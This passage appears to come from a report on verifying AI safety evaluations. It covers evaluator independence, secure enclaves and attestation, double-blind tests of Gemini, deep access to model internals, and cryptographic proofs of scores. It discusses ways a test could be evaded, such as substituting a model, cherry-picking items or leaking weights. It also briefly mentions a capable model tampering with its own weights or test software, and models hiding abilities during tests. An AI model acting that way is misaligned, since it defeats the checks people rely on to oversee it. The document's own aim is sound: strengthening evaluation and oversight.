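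The code doesn't say how many items a benchmark needs or how often a scorer may be wrong, so regulators have to judge rigour case by case. To help them, developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples from the invented company's suite would probably be enough to suggest that it consists mostly of crude requests. They would be much less likely to expose the scorer. If it wrongly passed 12 of the 400 responses, or 3%, the chance that five random samples would include at least one of them is:

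1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

The AI Office can ask for more, but it needs a reason to be suspicious and enough experts to read what it receives. However large the sample, someone would also have to compare it with an independent list of kinds of misuse to see which ones the suite leaves out.

### Independence and its price

Companies have real reasons to limit what reviewers see and publish. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious people, and that details about computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Secrets can also leak from more places once they are shared. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a company could reasonably want to check the security of anyone who receives its unreleased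 models.

Concerns about confidentiality can also give a company influence over its reviewers. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who work on its premises. It can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible grounds, but a company could also cite confidentiality to exclude a critic. A similar risk arises when a company must approve what reviewers write. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications team as well as its lawyers, and it is not clear why protecting confidential information would require the communications team's approval.

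Sato defended this kind of review when commenting on METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5. He listed what METR had removed, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the removals had not affected the conclusions or tone. He thought such a process was reasonable for a public document that was not meant as robust oversight. This defence weakens as governments and companies start to treat these documents as oversight.

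In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that accountants would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. However, the field is so small that a strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. A second reviewer from outside that social circle would help more than disclosure does.

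Payment is easier to separate from the result. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive the loss of any one company's cooperation. Accenture's position is less clear, because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding such work. An evaluator that has built a large business around one developer has more to lose from a harsh report.

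Authority is a harder problem than money. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke whatever power METR has. METR could still tell the public that it had lost access, which might embarrass Anthropic, but it couldn't force the company to show it the next evaluation.

METR has published serious criticism of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is good evidence that its reviewers don't simply write what the companies want. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in both its May and October reviews, and OpenAI had not asked it to judge the release of gpt-oss. These reviews therefore can't show how well the arrangements would work if a reviewer concluded that a company was about to release a dangerous model.

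## How can a model be tested when neither the questions nor the weights may be seen?

The reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly examined tests and records that belonged to the companies. An evaluator with its own secret test doesn't want to show the developer the questions, and the developer won't hand over the model's weights. Both sides could instead send their secrets to a secure enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment. This is a hardware-isolated, encrypted part of a computer whose contents neither side can read, and neither can the machine's operator.

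Chip makers designed enclaves for people who rent computers. If a hospital processes patient records on a cloud provider's machines, the provider could read the records. It could also run a different program from the one the hospital requested and send back false results. An enclave must therefore hide the data and prove which software is handling it. Trask and colleagues explain how it does this in their account of the 2026 double-blind tests.

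### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

The process starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates showing which public keys belong to genuine chips. If the secret numbers leaked, somebody could forge signatures, and none of the later steps would be reliable.

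To hide the data, the chip uses a different key, which it creates each time an enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with this key, and software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. A technician who removed the memory or copied the disk would get only scrambled data.

Encryption doesn't protect the data if the software in the enclave sends it to someone, so users also need to know what that software is. A computer loads its software in layers, from the basic firmware through the operating system to the application. Each layer calculates the next layer's hash before starting it, a step engineers call measurement. The hash is the same kind of fingerprint that the invented company could publish for its file of questions.

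The chip then puts all the fingerprints into a report and signs it with its private key, a process called hardware attestation. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started, and only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with that key. Without this key, a dishonest operator could show users a genuine report from one machine and collect their data on another. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* uses the term "deployment integrity" for the resulting assurance that software is running unaltered on a chip.

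A fingerprint alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. To learn which program, users need its source code and a reproducible build, which is a way to turn that code into a bit-for-bit identical file. Anyone can then compute the expected fingerprint, and a single person who gets a different result can expose a substituted program.

Users send their data only if the report passes every check. They check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare each fingerprint with the one they expect. They also check that the report includes a random number they have just chosen, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.

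The fingerprints describe the software only as it was when it loaded. If the operating system allowed remote log-in, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report, so enclave software has to disable remote log-in and restrict outgoing messages. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation might one day stop a highly capable model that tampered with its own weights or test software, because the fingerprint would no longer match. Their warning about remote log-in suggests that an ordinary report would not be enough for this, and that the enclave would have to measure its software repeatedly during the test.

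Enclaves reduce the need for trust but don't remove it. The lowest layers of software in the chip are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues conclude that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the guarantees. That conclusion assumes the hardware works as designed, but researchers have repeatedly found flaws that let someone who controls a machine bypass an enclave's protection. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws, and users can reject a chip whose report shows outdated firmware, but neither helps against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

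The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, accepts that enclaves shield data from direct inspection by administrators but warns users about the remaining risks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current enclaves would withstand a determined attacker, and suggests that secure evaluations might need new AI chips.

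### An audit that users can check

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to design a procedure that covers both the test of a model and its later use by customers. The auditor first agrees with a regulator on the questions and the scoring program. The rest of the procedure has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** Some enclaves have too little memory for a large model, so the developer may need to compress it by storing each weight less precisely, which is known as quantisation. The developer checks the enclave's report, encrypts the model and uploads it. Software in the enclave compresses the model, and the chip signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the two versions. The developer gets the compressed model back in encrypted form, and the statement goes into a public log.
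2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check a newly started enclave. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and releases a single overall result. A signed statement in the public log ties this result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program.
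3. **User verification.** Another enclave runs the model for customers. It looks up the signed statements in the log and shuts down if the model's fingerprint is different. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and gets back a reply with a signed statement that links the model, its audit result, the prompt and the reply.

The last stage would make it hard for a company to test one model and sell another. Users of Llama 4, for example, could have seen that its fingerprint didn't match that of the customised version on Chatbot Arena. A customer who received a dangerous reply could also give the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

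These guarantees depend on exactly what the chip signs. The paper describes a result tied to the model and the questions, but in its audit pseudocode the chip signs only the fingerprints of the model and the test materials. A real system would have to sign the result as well, or someone could attach a better score to a genuine signed statement.

The preparation stage can show that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues describe an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation, but their procedure can't prove this, so a tester would have to measure it.

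### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design by running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small public model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ToxicChat (which checks for toxic replies) and a test of summarising news articles. Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU, the chip that normally does most of a model's calculations, so the enclave ran a compressed version of the model on ordinary processor cores. The table compares this set-up with three that had no enclave. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

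| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction and conclusion state that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure is for four ordinary cores ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU.

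Most of that difference has little to do with secrecy. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine and could use only some of its cores. The remaining factor of 21.7 came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that the overhead could be as low as fivefold with a suitable GPU.

Even the slow version might be good enough for a short test. If a model answered 400 questions with 250 tokens each, the enclave would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, while the GPU would take eight minutes and cost 12 cents. The enclave would be impractical for long agent tasks. A hundred tasks of a million tokens each would cost about $5,800 and take a single enclave 20 months.

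The compressed model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the model on the GPU. With 500 questions, the standard error of that gap is only about 3 points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compressed model's lower precision and to a different limit on text length. The rate of toxic replies was similar, at 2.4% in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU, but these rates represent only 12 and 13 replies, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect on safety.

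Everyone involved in the prototype would also have to trust Amazon, which supplies the enclave technology and runs the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several companies' hardware so that people can choose which signature to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If each of three platforms independently had a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all three signatures were worthless would be 0.05³, or about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one platform leaked the secrets would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

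### A rehearsal in 2024

An enclave normally protects one customer from a cloud provider, but in a double-blind evaluation it has to protect two users from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate how this can work using a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the enclave's report to confirm that the enclave is running this program, then uploads a balance. In an evaluation, one party uploads a model and the other uploads a set of questions.

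OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using its program PySyft to manage the uploads and approvals. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the government's questions, so neither side risked any real secrets. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and used an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

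GPU support matters because an enclave on the main processor doesn't automatically protect data it sends to another chip. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes solving this with either an AI chip that has its own enclave support or a secure bridge from the processor's enclave to an ordinary AI chip.

Each organisation supplied a mock version of its secret, with invented contents in the same format. A researcher used the mocks to write the evaluation code, and both organisations reviewed and approved it before the enclave received the model and the data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96% of the time reaching agreement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure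 of under two hours for the run itself.

The same case study concludes that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce joint control over an evaluation. The pilot is good evidence that the software worked, but weaker evidence about the negotiation, because it used only public files, which made a stranger's program much easier to approve. Its five rows were also far too few to measure anything about the model. The outside researcher could see the model's entire architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real test.

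### Checking code without reading all of it

The millionaires could both read the whole program. AI companies often can't allow this because the code that runs their models contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may also want to hide how it scores the answers. If each side has to approve code it can't read, either could hide an instruction in its own code that copies the other's secrets out of the enclave.

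Trask and colleagues' solution works because even a valuable program consists of ordinary steps, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. Public software libraries provide these steps, and the company's secret is how it combines them. The company can therefore black out the sensitive lines and let a checking program confirm that they use only steps from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden lines do, but it knows they can't transmit its questions. The evaluator can black out parts of its own code in the same way.

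With this addition, a double-blind evaluation has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed report and checks it.
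4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions.
5. Each party uploads its secrets and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with proof that the hidden lines use only approved steps, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

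The last step needs particular care because the result can also leak secrets. A four-digit score has 10,000 possible values, so it can convey only about 13 bits of information. Even a malicious scoring program could therefore leak almost none of a model with billions of weights, but a program that returned thousands of pages of text could leak much more. Whoever approves the code has to consider the program's output as well as what stays inside the enclave.

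### The 2026 tests of Gemini

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind allowed two outside organisations to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in this way. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, went first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. "Frontier-class" is a generous description, since Google had released the model a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest in its family. But its weights were secret, unlike GPT-2's.

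AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It tests how models respond to dangerous requests, including those about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve to replace old ones, and AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. Their writers had worked under strict confidentiality rules. AVERI's representatives had helped define the hazards, but MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within the groups that wrote the definitions. Singapore's institute brought its own secret prompts to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

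| | 2024 pilot | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, which is public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with private weights |
| Questions | Five rows of public biology data | Unused AILuminate prompts, then Singapore's private prompts |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google, which also owns the model |
| Model's code | Fully visible to the outside researcher | Partly hidden |

The tests produced no public scores, so the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini is. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses in its test, then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts AVERI used, and they call the AILuminate material version 1.0 in one passage and version 1.4 in another. The pilot is evidence that the method can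 work with a private model.

AVERI's staff graded the responses, so the enclave could certify only how the model produced them. In Schnabl and colleagues' procedure, the scoring program runs inside the enclave and its fingerprint becomes part of the signed record. AVERI's human graders can notice a harmful response that a scoring program would pass, but outsiders would have to trust AVERI's account of the grading even if it published a score.

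Readers would also need evidence that the model in the enclave was the one that Google's customers use. Trask and colleagues describe no equivalent of Schnabl and colleagues' fingerprint check, so in principle a developer could upload an unusually cautious version for the test. An evaluator could check for this by sending the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public service, with random word choice turned off, and comparing the replies. This might not detect a version that differed only in its responses to dangerous requests.

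### Google on both sides

The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud provider would need the chip manufacturer's help to break it, and neither has much reason to spy on a customer. In these tests, Google ran the cloud and also owned the model, so it was the party from which the evaluators most needed to hide their questions. The argument could still hold if Intel and NVIDIA, which made the chips, refused to help Google, and if the evaluators could check the enclave without relying on Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three limitations, each of which left AVERI relying on Google to some extent.

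The first concerns the code that ran the model. Rewriting it to use only public software would have been too much work for the pilot, so some of Google's own code remained. AVERI could not inspect all of that code or confirm that it used only approved steps, which removes much of the protection against hidden instructions. AVERI knew about this and accepted it.

The operating system in the enclave had a less serious weakness. Google publishes its source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that turns the code into a finished file. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. AVERI could check that the fingerprint matched the one Google had published, but couldn't calculate the expected fingerprint itself.

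Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. If AVERI relied on those services, Google could in principle have approved a false report without help from Intel or NVIDIA. In that case, the collusion argument fails, because it assumes that two companies would have to cooperate.

None of this suggests that Google read the questions. To do so deliberately, its staff would have had to falsify a report or hide a leak in the model's code, just to learn the answers to an unpublished test of a cheap, year-old model. The temptation would be much greater if the result decided whether Google could release its best model. Isaac and colleagues announced without qualification that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and they expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Evaluators running those tests would have the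 most reason to want to check the enclave without Google's help.

The pilot protects better against accidental contamination. The questions stay encrypted in the enclave, so ordinary logging systems should never receive them. Google's control over so much of the set-up matters less for this purpose.

An evaluator could remove much of the remaining dependence by running the enclave on another company's cloud, as was done in 2024. Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines, although in theory the enclave would protect them there as well as it protects an evaluator's questions on Google's. Whether Google agreed to this would be a good indication of how much it trusts the technology. Alternatively, someone else could verify the report. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues point out that anyone could run a verification service, but users would have to trust whoever ran it.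 A government institute might be well suited to running one for its own tests.

The evidence about the pilot also comes mostly from the organisations that took part. Half of the technical report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google, including its lead author, Andrew Trask, who is also affiliated with OpenMined. Google is among OpenMined's early funders. Brundage says AVERI took no payment for the work, although MINT Research notes that AVERI accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other companies. The report describes its limitations openly, but it would be useful for security researchers with no stake in the project to try to extract dummy questions from the same set-up.

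### Speed, size and paperwork

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave at less than 5%. They cite a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and report no measurement of their own. The slowdown depends on the task. An H100 calculates at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but encryption slows its communication with the main processor, so a program that sends many small instructions back and forth loses more time.

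Model size is a bigger obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips to hold its weights, and the enclave would have to protect the connections between them. In mid-2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated secure evaluation in enclaves as medium in feasibility and estimated that it would take one to four years. The Gemini tests took place near the start of that period, but Trask and colleagues still list multi-chip clusters as their next goal.

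The pilot's main requirement was people's time. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as in 2024, and hope the process will eventually be as simple as the padlock icon that marks a secure website. Each approval requires skilled reviewers, and a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need many approvals. Standard code that both sides had already examined would reduce the work, because they would have to review only the changes.

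Demand for such tests may grow as laws begin to require outside audits. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers of the most advanced models to commission independent audits from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such rules require security and privacy but offer little guidance on how to achieve them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that organisations have built.

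### Access to a model's internal workings

In the Gemini tests, the evaluators saw only what the model wrote. Some safety questions are hard to answer from that alone, because a model might hide an ability during a test or retain dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings to find such risks, and discussed how companies could allow this safely.

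*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) develops a design in which the model runs in an enclave and the evaluator works through a standard interface. The interface provides useful signals from inside the model without revealing the weights, and separate controls limit what information can leave. The design includes three ways to divide control of the facility, because developers may trust different parties.

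*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists the main kinds of access. An evaluator could record activations, which are the numbers a model calculates at each stage of processing text, or change them to see how the model's behaviour changes. In models that send different words to different specialised parts, the evaluator could see which parts are active. The evaluator could also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output.

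These signals can reveal much more than a score. Suppose one stage of a model multiplies a list of 6,000 numbers, *x*, by a table of secret weights, *W*, to produce another list, *y*:

*y* = *Wx*

An evaluator who could export both lists for 6,000 suitably different inputs could place them side by side in two tables, *X* and *Y*, and calculate the weights almost exactly:

*W* = *YX*⁻¹

Real models also have more complicated stages, but the example shows why a developer would refuse to let raw activations leave the enclave. An evaluator rarely needs them outside. For example, to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested, the evaluator can train a small program on the activations inside the enclave and export only the program's accuracy. The export controls must limit the total information released across all the evaluator's requests, because thousands of results that each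 look harmless could be combined into a useful copy of part of the model.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested the design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe the trial for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, so they have a commercial interest in its success. The trial used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as it runs. The enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time with the tool attached, compared with roughly 5% to 7% in ordinary use.

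Most of the extra delay came from a GPU shortcut that the tool has to turn off. A GPU normally records the hundreds of instructions for producing a token and replays them with a single command. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the processor has to send every instruction separately through the encrypted connection. Turning the shortcut off without attaching the tool produced nearly all of the same slowdown.

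The 33% to 38% figure also understates how much looking inside a model slows it down, because both of the runs it compares ran without the shortcut. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's detailed timings, the same work took 0.445 seconds when run ordinarily without an enclave and 2.168 seconds with the tool and the enclave, nearly five times as long. Most of that increase would occur even without encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the shortcut for the parts of the model that the evaluator isn't examining, but nobody had yet built this into the tool.

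The trial covered a much larger model than the Gemini tests did, and it suggests that this kind of access need not be too slow to use. It is weaker evidence that the controls would stop a determined thief. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for use but notes that the interface for evaluators still needs to be built and tested. A convincing test would give skilled attackers an ordinary evaluator's access and a few weeks to reconstruct part of a model. The organisers would already know the model's weights, so they could measure exactly how much had leaked.

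## What can cryptographic proofs show about a secret test?

An enclave protects a secret test only as long as nobody finds a flaw in the hardware. Cryptographic proofs depend on mathematics instead, and outsiders can check them without special chips. The proofs build on the fingerprint that the invented company could publish before its test. Cryptographers call such a fingerprint a commitment because it fixes a file's contents without revealing them.

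### One fingerprint for 400 items

If the company fingerprints its 400 items as a single file, nobody can check any item until the company reveals them all. A hash tree removes this drawback. Suppose a test has only four items, A, B, C and D, and H is the hash function. The company fingerprints each item, then fingerprints the results in pairs until only one fingerprint is left, known as the root:

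root = H(H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)))

The company publishes only the root. To prove later that C belonged to the test, it reveals C and two fingerprints, H(D) and H(H(A), H(B)). Anyone can recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. The company can't substitute a new item for C, because finding one that produces the same root is practically impossible.

Each extra level doubles the number of items a tree can hold, so 400 items need nine levels (2⁹ = 512). Revealing one item requires nine extra fingerprints, or 288 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The calculation is also fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 0.007 milliseconds per entry for a tree that holds a model's internal calculations.

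Revealing C also exposes the fingerprint of D, so someone who had guessed the text of D could fingerprint their guess and compare the two fingerprints. The company should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to each item before fingerprinting it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) does the same for a tree of model calculations.

Once the root is published, a regulator can pick 20 positions at random and ask to see those items. The company can't choose its best 20, write better ones for the inspection or replace items after seeing the results.

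The root shows that the items existed by a certain date, but not that nobody had already tried them. The company could test its model on 600 items, discard the 200 on which it did worst, and then publish a root for the other 400. It could also publish ten roots for ten suites and later report only the best result. A public register could make this harder if companies had to enter each root well before the model was finished and report a result for every entry. Even then, a company could commit to a test as poor as the invented company's.

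### Proving a score

A commitment can't show how the model answered. For that, the company needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Suppose the company has a test of biology knowledge and wants to prove this statement: "The model with this fingerprint scored 83% on the items with that fingerprint." If the test has 400 items, the proof must establish that:

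- the secret weights match the model's published fingerprint;
- the secret questions and answers match the published root, and there are exactly 400 of them;
- the model gives certain responses to those questions;
- the agreed scoring program marks 332 of the responses as correct.

All of these are calculations, so the company can write them as a long list of equations. It commits to every number in them, then must pass a check at a random point it could not have predicted.

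Multiplying tables of numbers, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows why one random test can replace millions of separate checks. Suppose the company claims that multiplying tables *X* and *W* gives *Y*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether:

*Yr* = *X*(*Wr*)

The two sides always match if *Y* is right, but if even one entry is wrong, they match for only a tiny fraction of the possible choices of *r*. A zero-knowledge proof applies a similar test to committed and disguised values, so the checker never sees the tables.

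The company must commit to *Y* before it learns *r*, because otherwise it could construct a wrong *Y* that passed. In practice, it usually calculates the random numbers by hashing its own commitments, so it can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

Whoever produces the proof needs both the weights and the questions. This works for an internal evaluation, because the company already has both, but not for an independent evaluator who wants to hide the questions from the company.

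### The first full design

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first complete demonstration of such proofs for many kinds of model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no conversation between the two sides.) Their procedure has four steps:

1. The company converts its model into equations. Software produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
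2. The company runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and records the inputs and outputs.
3. It produces a proof for each output, including the fingerprint of the weights, and bundles the proofs together.
4. Later, a user who doubts that a reply came from the tested model can demand a proof for that reply with the same fingerprint.

A simple bundle of proofs reveals every output, which a competitor could use to train a copycat model. The company could instead make a further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the accuracy. This is easiest for multiple-choice tests. For a programming test, the company would also have to prove that it had correctly run the code the model wrote.

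Proving time depended mainly on how many operations a model performed. A small image classifier with 19,800 weights took 3.1 seconds per proof. The largest language model, a version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 weights, took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and its proving key filled 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. Since each token needs its own proof, proving one-token answers to 400 multiple-choice questions would have taken a single machine about 13 days.

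South and colleagues designed the system mainly for public tests. They point out that a company could easily hide the questions too, but that a score on an unknown test means nothing by itself. They suggest comparing two models on the same secret test, or proving separate facts about the questions.

### What proofs cost now

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, applied a system called ZK-DeepSeek to parts of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. The system divides the model's calculations into small pieces, produces a zero-knowledge proof for each one and merges the proofs. Proving one multiplication, of a 24 × 7,168 table by a 7,168 × 512 table, took about 57 hours (204,138 seconds) on a workstation. A full run of the model involves many such multiplications, and Wang gives no proving time for the whole model.

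Proofs about the weights took about 95% of those 57 hours, and Wang says later multiplications can reuse these proofs. But reusing them must not let the company learn the random numbers in advance, for the reason given above.

Two results from November 2026 greatly reduced the cost of these proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved complete runs of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. Proving a run of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, proving 400 items of 4,096 tokens each, including the responses, would take about ten hours and cost about $26.

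Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and 50 runs of a 400-item test would produce more than that. Sable is therefore meant for open models. The checker also has to know the prompt, so Sable can't yet prove a score on hidden questions.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. One GPU can prove about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 passages, each 1,024 tokens long. By default, each proof covers only the most likely next token after a passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At that rate, proofs for 400 questions would take about an hour if each question fitted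 into one passage. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

| System | Size of model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | One token | 2,781 seconds | Yes |
| ZK-DeepSeek, 2025 | 671 billion | One multiplication for 24 tokens | 204,138 seconds | Yes |
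| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | A run of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion | The next token after each of 24 passages | About 220 seconds | Yes |

These systems ran on different machines, and ZK-DeepSeek made its proofs on an ordinary processor, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better mathematics. Older methods are still slow even on small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large with 16 tokens of text and 32 processor threads.

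FlashProve was designed for customers who want to know which model answered them, and who already know their prompts. To prove the 83% statement, a company would also have to hide the questions and answers, prove that it ran the scorer correctly, and add up the marks. This adds little work if the scorer just compares letters, but if the scorer is a second language model, the company has to prove that model's calculations too.

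### A slightly different model

A proof requires exact arithmetic, but language models normally use rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of simultaneous users. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which is not quite the same model. In Solberg's tests, the most likely next token from the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points lower on MMLU than the originals.

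A proved score of 83% therefore applies to the whole-number version. If the company serves its customers the original, that version's score might differ by a point or two. Solberg's task benchmarks covered general knowledge and mathematics, so a safety evaluator would still need to check whether both versions refuse the same requests. The company could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version instead.

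Song tries to avoid the substitution by letting the model run normally and checking random parts of the calculation, allowing for rounding. When half the calculation is wrong, ten random checks catch an error 99.9% of the time. This works well against a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because that makes most of the calculation wrong.

Spot checks are much weaker protection for a benchmark score, because a company can raise the score by changing very little. Suppose each response has 250 tokens, and the company changes only the final answer letter from wrong to right. Checking ten random tokens in each response would catch a given change 4% of the time. If the company altered 20 responses out of 400, it would gain 5 percentage points and have a 44% chance of going undetected. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the system's guarantees. At the default settings,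 a company could replace almost half of the tokens in every response and still pass.

### When neither side can see both secrets

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing them to one another. In one common method, each party splits its secret numbers into random pieces. Suppose one of the company's weights is 7, and everyone agrees to keep only the last two digits of any sum. The company picks a random number, 52, keeps it, and sends the evaluator 55. The pieces add up to 107, whose last two digits are 07. The evaluator learns nothing about the weight from the 55, because the company's piece could be any number from 0 to 99.

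The evaluator splits the numbers in its questions in the same way. To add two secrets, each side adds its own pieces. To multiply them, the two sides have to exchange messages, and a large language model needs billions of multiplications for each token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the overhead.

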